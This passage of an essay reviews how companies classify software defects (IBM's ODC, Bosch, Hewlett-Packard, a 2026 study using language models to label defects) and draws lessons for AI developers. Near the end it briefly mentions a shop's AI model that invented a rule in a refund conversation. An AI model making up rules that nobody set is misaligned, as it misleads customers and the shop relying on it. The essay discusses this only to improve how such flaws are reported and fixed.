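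The people who read a finding may also lack the authority to act on it. Testers, for example, may see that design reviews are weak but be unable to change them. IBM's storage division reduced this problem by making ODC part of its approval process. Before releasing a product, each team had to show that somebody had analysed the product's defects and what the team was doing in response. Messmore advised another IBM site to do the same, because otherwise teams could ship products without using ODC. Such a rule requires teams to respond, but a team could satisfy it with a plan that it never carries out.

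### Labels that could be used against staff

People have less reason to classify defects honestly if a manager might use their answers to judge them. In *Reliability of feedback mechanism based on root cause*, Stochel, who worked at Motorola Solutions, gives the example that measuring programmers' productivity by lines of code discourages them from writing compact code. Stochel argues that root cause analysis has a subtler version of this problem. For instance, a programmer who expects blame for a coding mistake could record an unclear requirement as the cause.

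Holling, Méndez Fernández and Pretschner (2016), in *A Field Study on the Elicitation and Classification of Defects*, designed their method to account for this reluctance. In studies at four companies, they collected defects through personal interviews, which help to establish trust. They promised anonymity, and interviewers could explain that the researchers would use the defects and not judge them. These precautions are good evidence that researchers take the problem seriously, but they do not show how many companies abandoned classification because of it.

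### An AI-assisted study from 2026

*Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) describes a large, unnamed company that makes web-based systems for government, finance and healthcare. For years, its engineers had written down the cause of each defect and how they fixed it, but nobody had systematically analysed the several thousand notes.

Goruslu, a consultant at the company, took a random sample of 374 repaired defects from six systems. Language models, first GPT-4o and then versions of Claude Sonnet, sorted the defects into 11 types of failure, and people reviewed the results. A separate field with 18 classes recorded the human error behind each defect and where it arose. Engineers had chosen this class for 253 defects, and a model inferred it from the notes for the other 121.

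A senior manager who had not helped design the classes then classified 55 of the defects without seeing the existing labels. The manager's labels matched the existing ones for 85% of the failure types (kappa 0.84) and 80% of the origins (kappa 0.76). Goruslu also checked the 121 inferred origins against the records, and all of them seemed correct, but a blind check would probably have found some disagreements. Goruslu sensibly treats the manager's blind check as the main evidence of reliability.

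About 68% of the defects originated as coding errors, and errors in server code were about twice as common as errors in user-interface code. The company directed more of its reviews at server and database code and began to review assumptions about data before coding started. Developers also received private messages about the kind of mistake they repeated most often, with suggestions for avoiding it.

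Goruslu compared the three months before these messages began with the three months after, for the 19 developers who had done enough work in both periods. The last row of the table is the difference between the first two:

| Defects per completed task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defects | 0.42 | 0.34 | −19% |
| Types named in the developer's messages | 0.22 | 0.14 | −36% |
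| Other types | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |

Defects per hour worked fell by a similar amount, from 0.048 to 0.040, and 16 of the 19 developers improved. Only the types named in the messages became rarer, but this is weaker evidence for the messages than it looks. The company presumably chose those types because they had recently been common, and some would have become rarer anyway. Suppose a developer makes ten mistakes in three months, each equally likely to be any of five kinds. More often than not, chance alone will produce four or more mistakes of at least one kind. The developer would average only two mistakes of that kind in the next three months, even without reading the message.

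Chance of this sort could explain why the fall was concentrated in the named types, but not why the total fell. The company was also improving its reviews, the systems were maturing and the developers were gaining experience, any of which could have lowered the total. Defects in newer code may also have had less time to surface. Goruslu points to more complex work as the reason three developers got worse, and easier work could likewise explain some of the falls. Goruslu calls the result a tentative association and does not claim that the messages caused the fall.

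### What cheaper labels would solve

With the AI-assisted method, people spent 100 to 150 hours, or 16 to 24 minutes per defect, writing instructions for the models and checking and correcting their answers. This time covered several analyses, so it is not directly comparable with ODC's four minutes. Most of it went on reviewing and correcting the models' classifications, so the method would take much less human time if people checked only a sample and used it to estimate the error rate.

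Because a model can label defects with little effort, it could help companies fix classes that fit badly. Goruslu and two senior managers drafted the failure types with a model, tried them on small samples and removed overlaps. A company could also have a model relabel its old defects whenever the classes changed. People who know the product would still have to judge whether the classes are useful.

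Models could also help by searching thousands of notes that no employee has time to study, but only if the notes contain the facts. Many of the company's older entries were too brief to be informative, and part of the project was to persuade engineers to write better ones.

Using a model to label defects and chart the results in a minute instead of a week does not make the chart more useful if nobody has the authority or time to act on it. In the 2026 study, senior managers helped with the analysis and the company was prepared to change its reviews.

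They could even make it easier to use the data against staff. It is often hard to tell which engineer introduced a defect, because several people may have changed the same code. The company had Claude search the code's history to identify the engineer, subject to human review. The company replaced names with ID codes and promised never to use the results for pay, ranking or discipline, but two senior managers could still link the ID codes to names. Goruslu acknowledges that engineers therefore depend on the company keeping its promise.

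### How much the cases prove

These are the cases with the most detail:

| Case | Who classified | Defects | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM storage project | Programmers and testers | 288 | More code review in the next release | None with projects that did not use ODC |
| Spacecraft | Two researchers | 199 | Recommendations for later missions | None over time |
| Bosch | Developers | 68 in the reliability check | Review process | None yet after the change |
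| Hewlett-Packard | 22 engineers | 93 | Very little | 85 of the defects under another scheme |
| 2026 study | Engineers and language models | 374 | Targeted reviews and private messages | The same developers before the messages |

Each case comes from a single organisation, and none has a control group. In most, someone who had designed, adapted or promoted the method also judged how well it worked. Some analyses were done in hindsight, including IBM's 1992 pilot and the analysis of a start-up's blocked testing in *Test and Development Process Retrospective*.

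Several companies changed their reviews and tests in response to defect classification, which suggests that it can show a company where to direct them. The number of defects this prevents is unknown. Failures may be more common than the literature suggests, since a company that stops classifying defects has little reason to publish a paper about it.

### What AI developers could adopt

Before classifying any reports, an AI developer could decide who will act on the results. For example, its testers could compare the triggers in customers' reports with those in their own tests every three months. The release manager would then have to approve new tests or explain in writing why none were needed, a requirement similar to IBM's approval rule.

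The developer should also define its classes with the people who fix the flaws, and its corrections should include changes to procedures. A better procedure might have prevented the misunderstanding with a partner that partly caused Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests in 2026.

Protecting those who report their own mistakes matters for companies as well as individuals. If a regulator ranked developers by how many serious flaws they reported, developers would have a reason to classify their flaws as less serious.

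AI developers could also produce better evidence than the software companies did. A developer with 20 similar products could introduce a new kind of test in 10 of them, chosen at random, and compare how often flaws appear in the two groups after release. The developer should count flaws per thousand conversations and look for them equally hard in each group. Otherwise the new tests might seem to make the products worse because people were looking harder for flaws in that group.

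Other lessons from software companies depend on one company controlling the whole process. A company can learn what mix of defects is normal for its own products, but it cannot safely assume that another company's mix applies to them. Lutz and Mikulski found few coding defects among their spacecraft anomalies, but they note that implementation defects took up 75% of the effort in Lucent's retrospective. The two studies also covered different stages of a product's life, so an AI developer could not use either result to predict its own mix of defects.

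Following up on a finding is harder when the work is divided between companies. Bosch could change its function reviews because its own staff wrote and reviewed the specifications. The shop in the refund example can't retrain the model, and the model's developer may never see the conversation in which the model invented a rule. The two companies could agree in their contract which logs the shop will supply and who at the developer has to respond.
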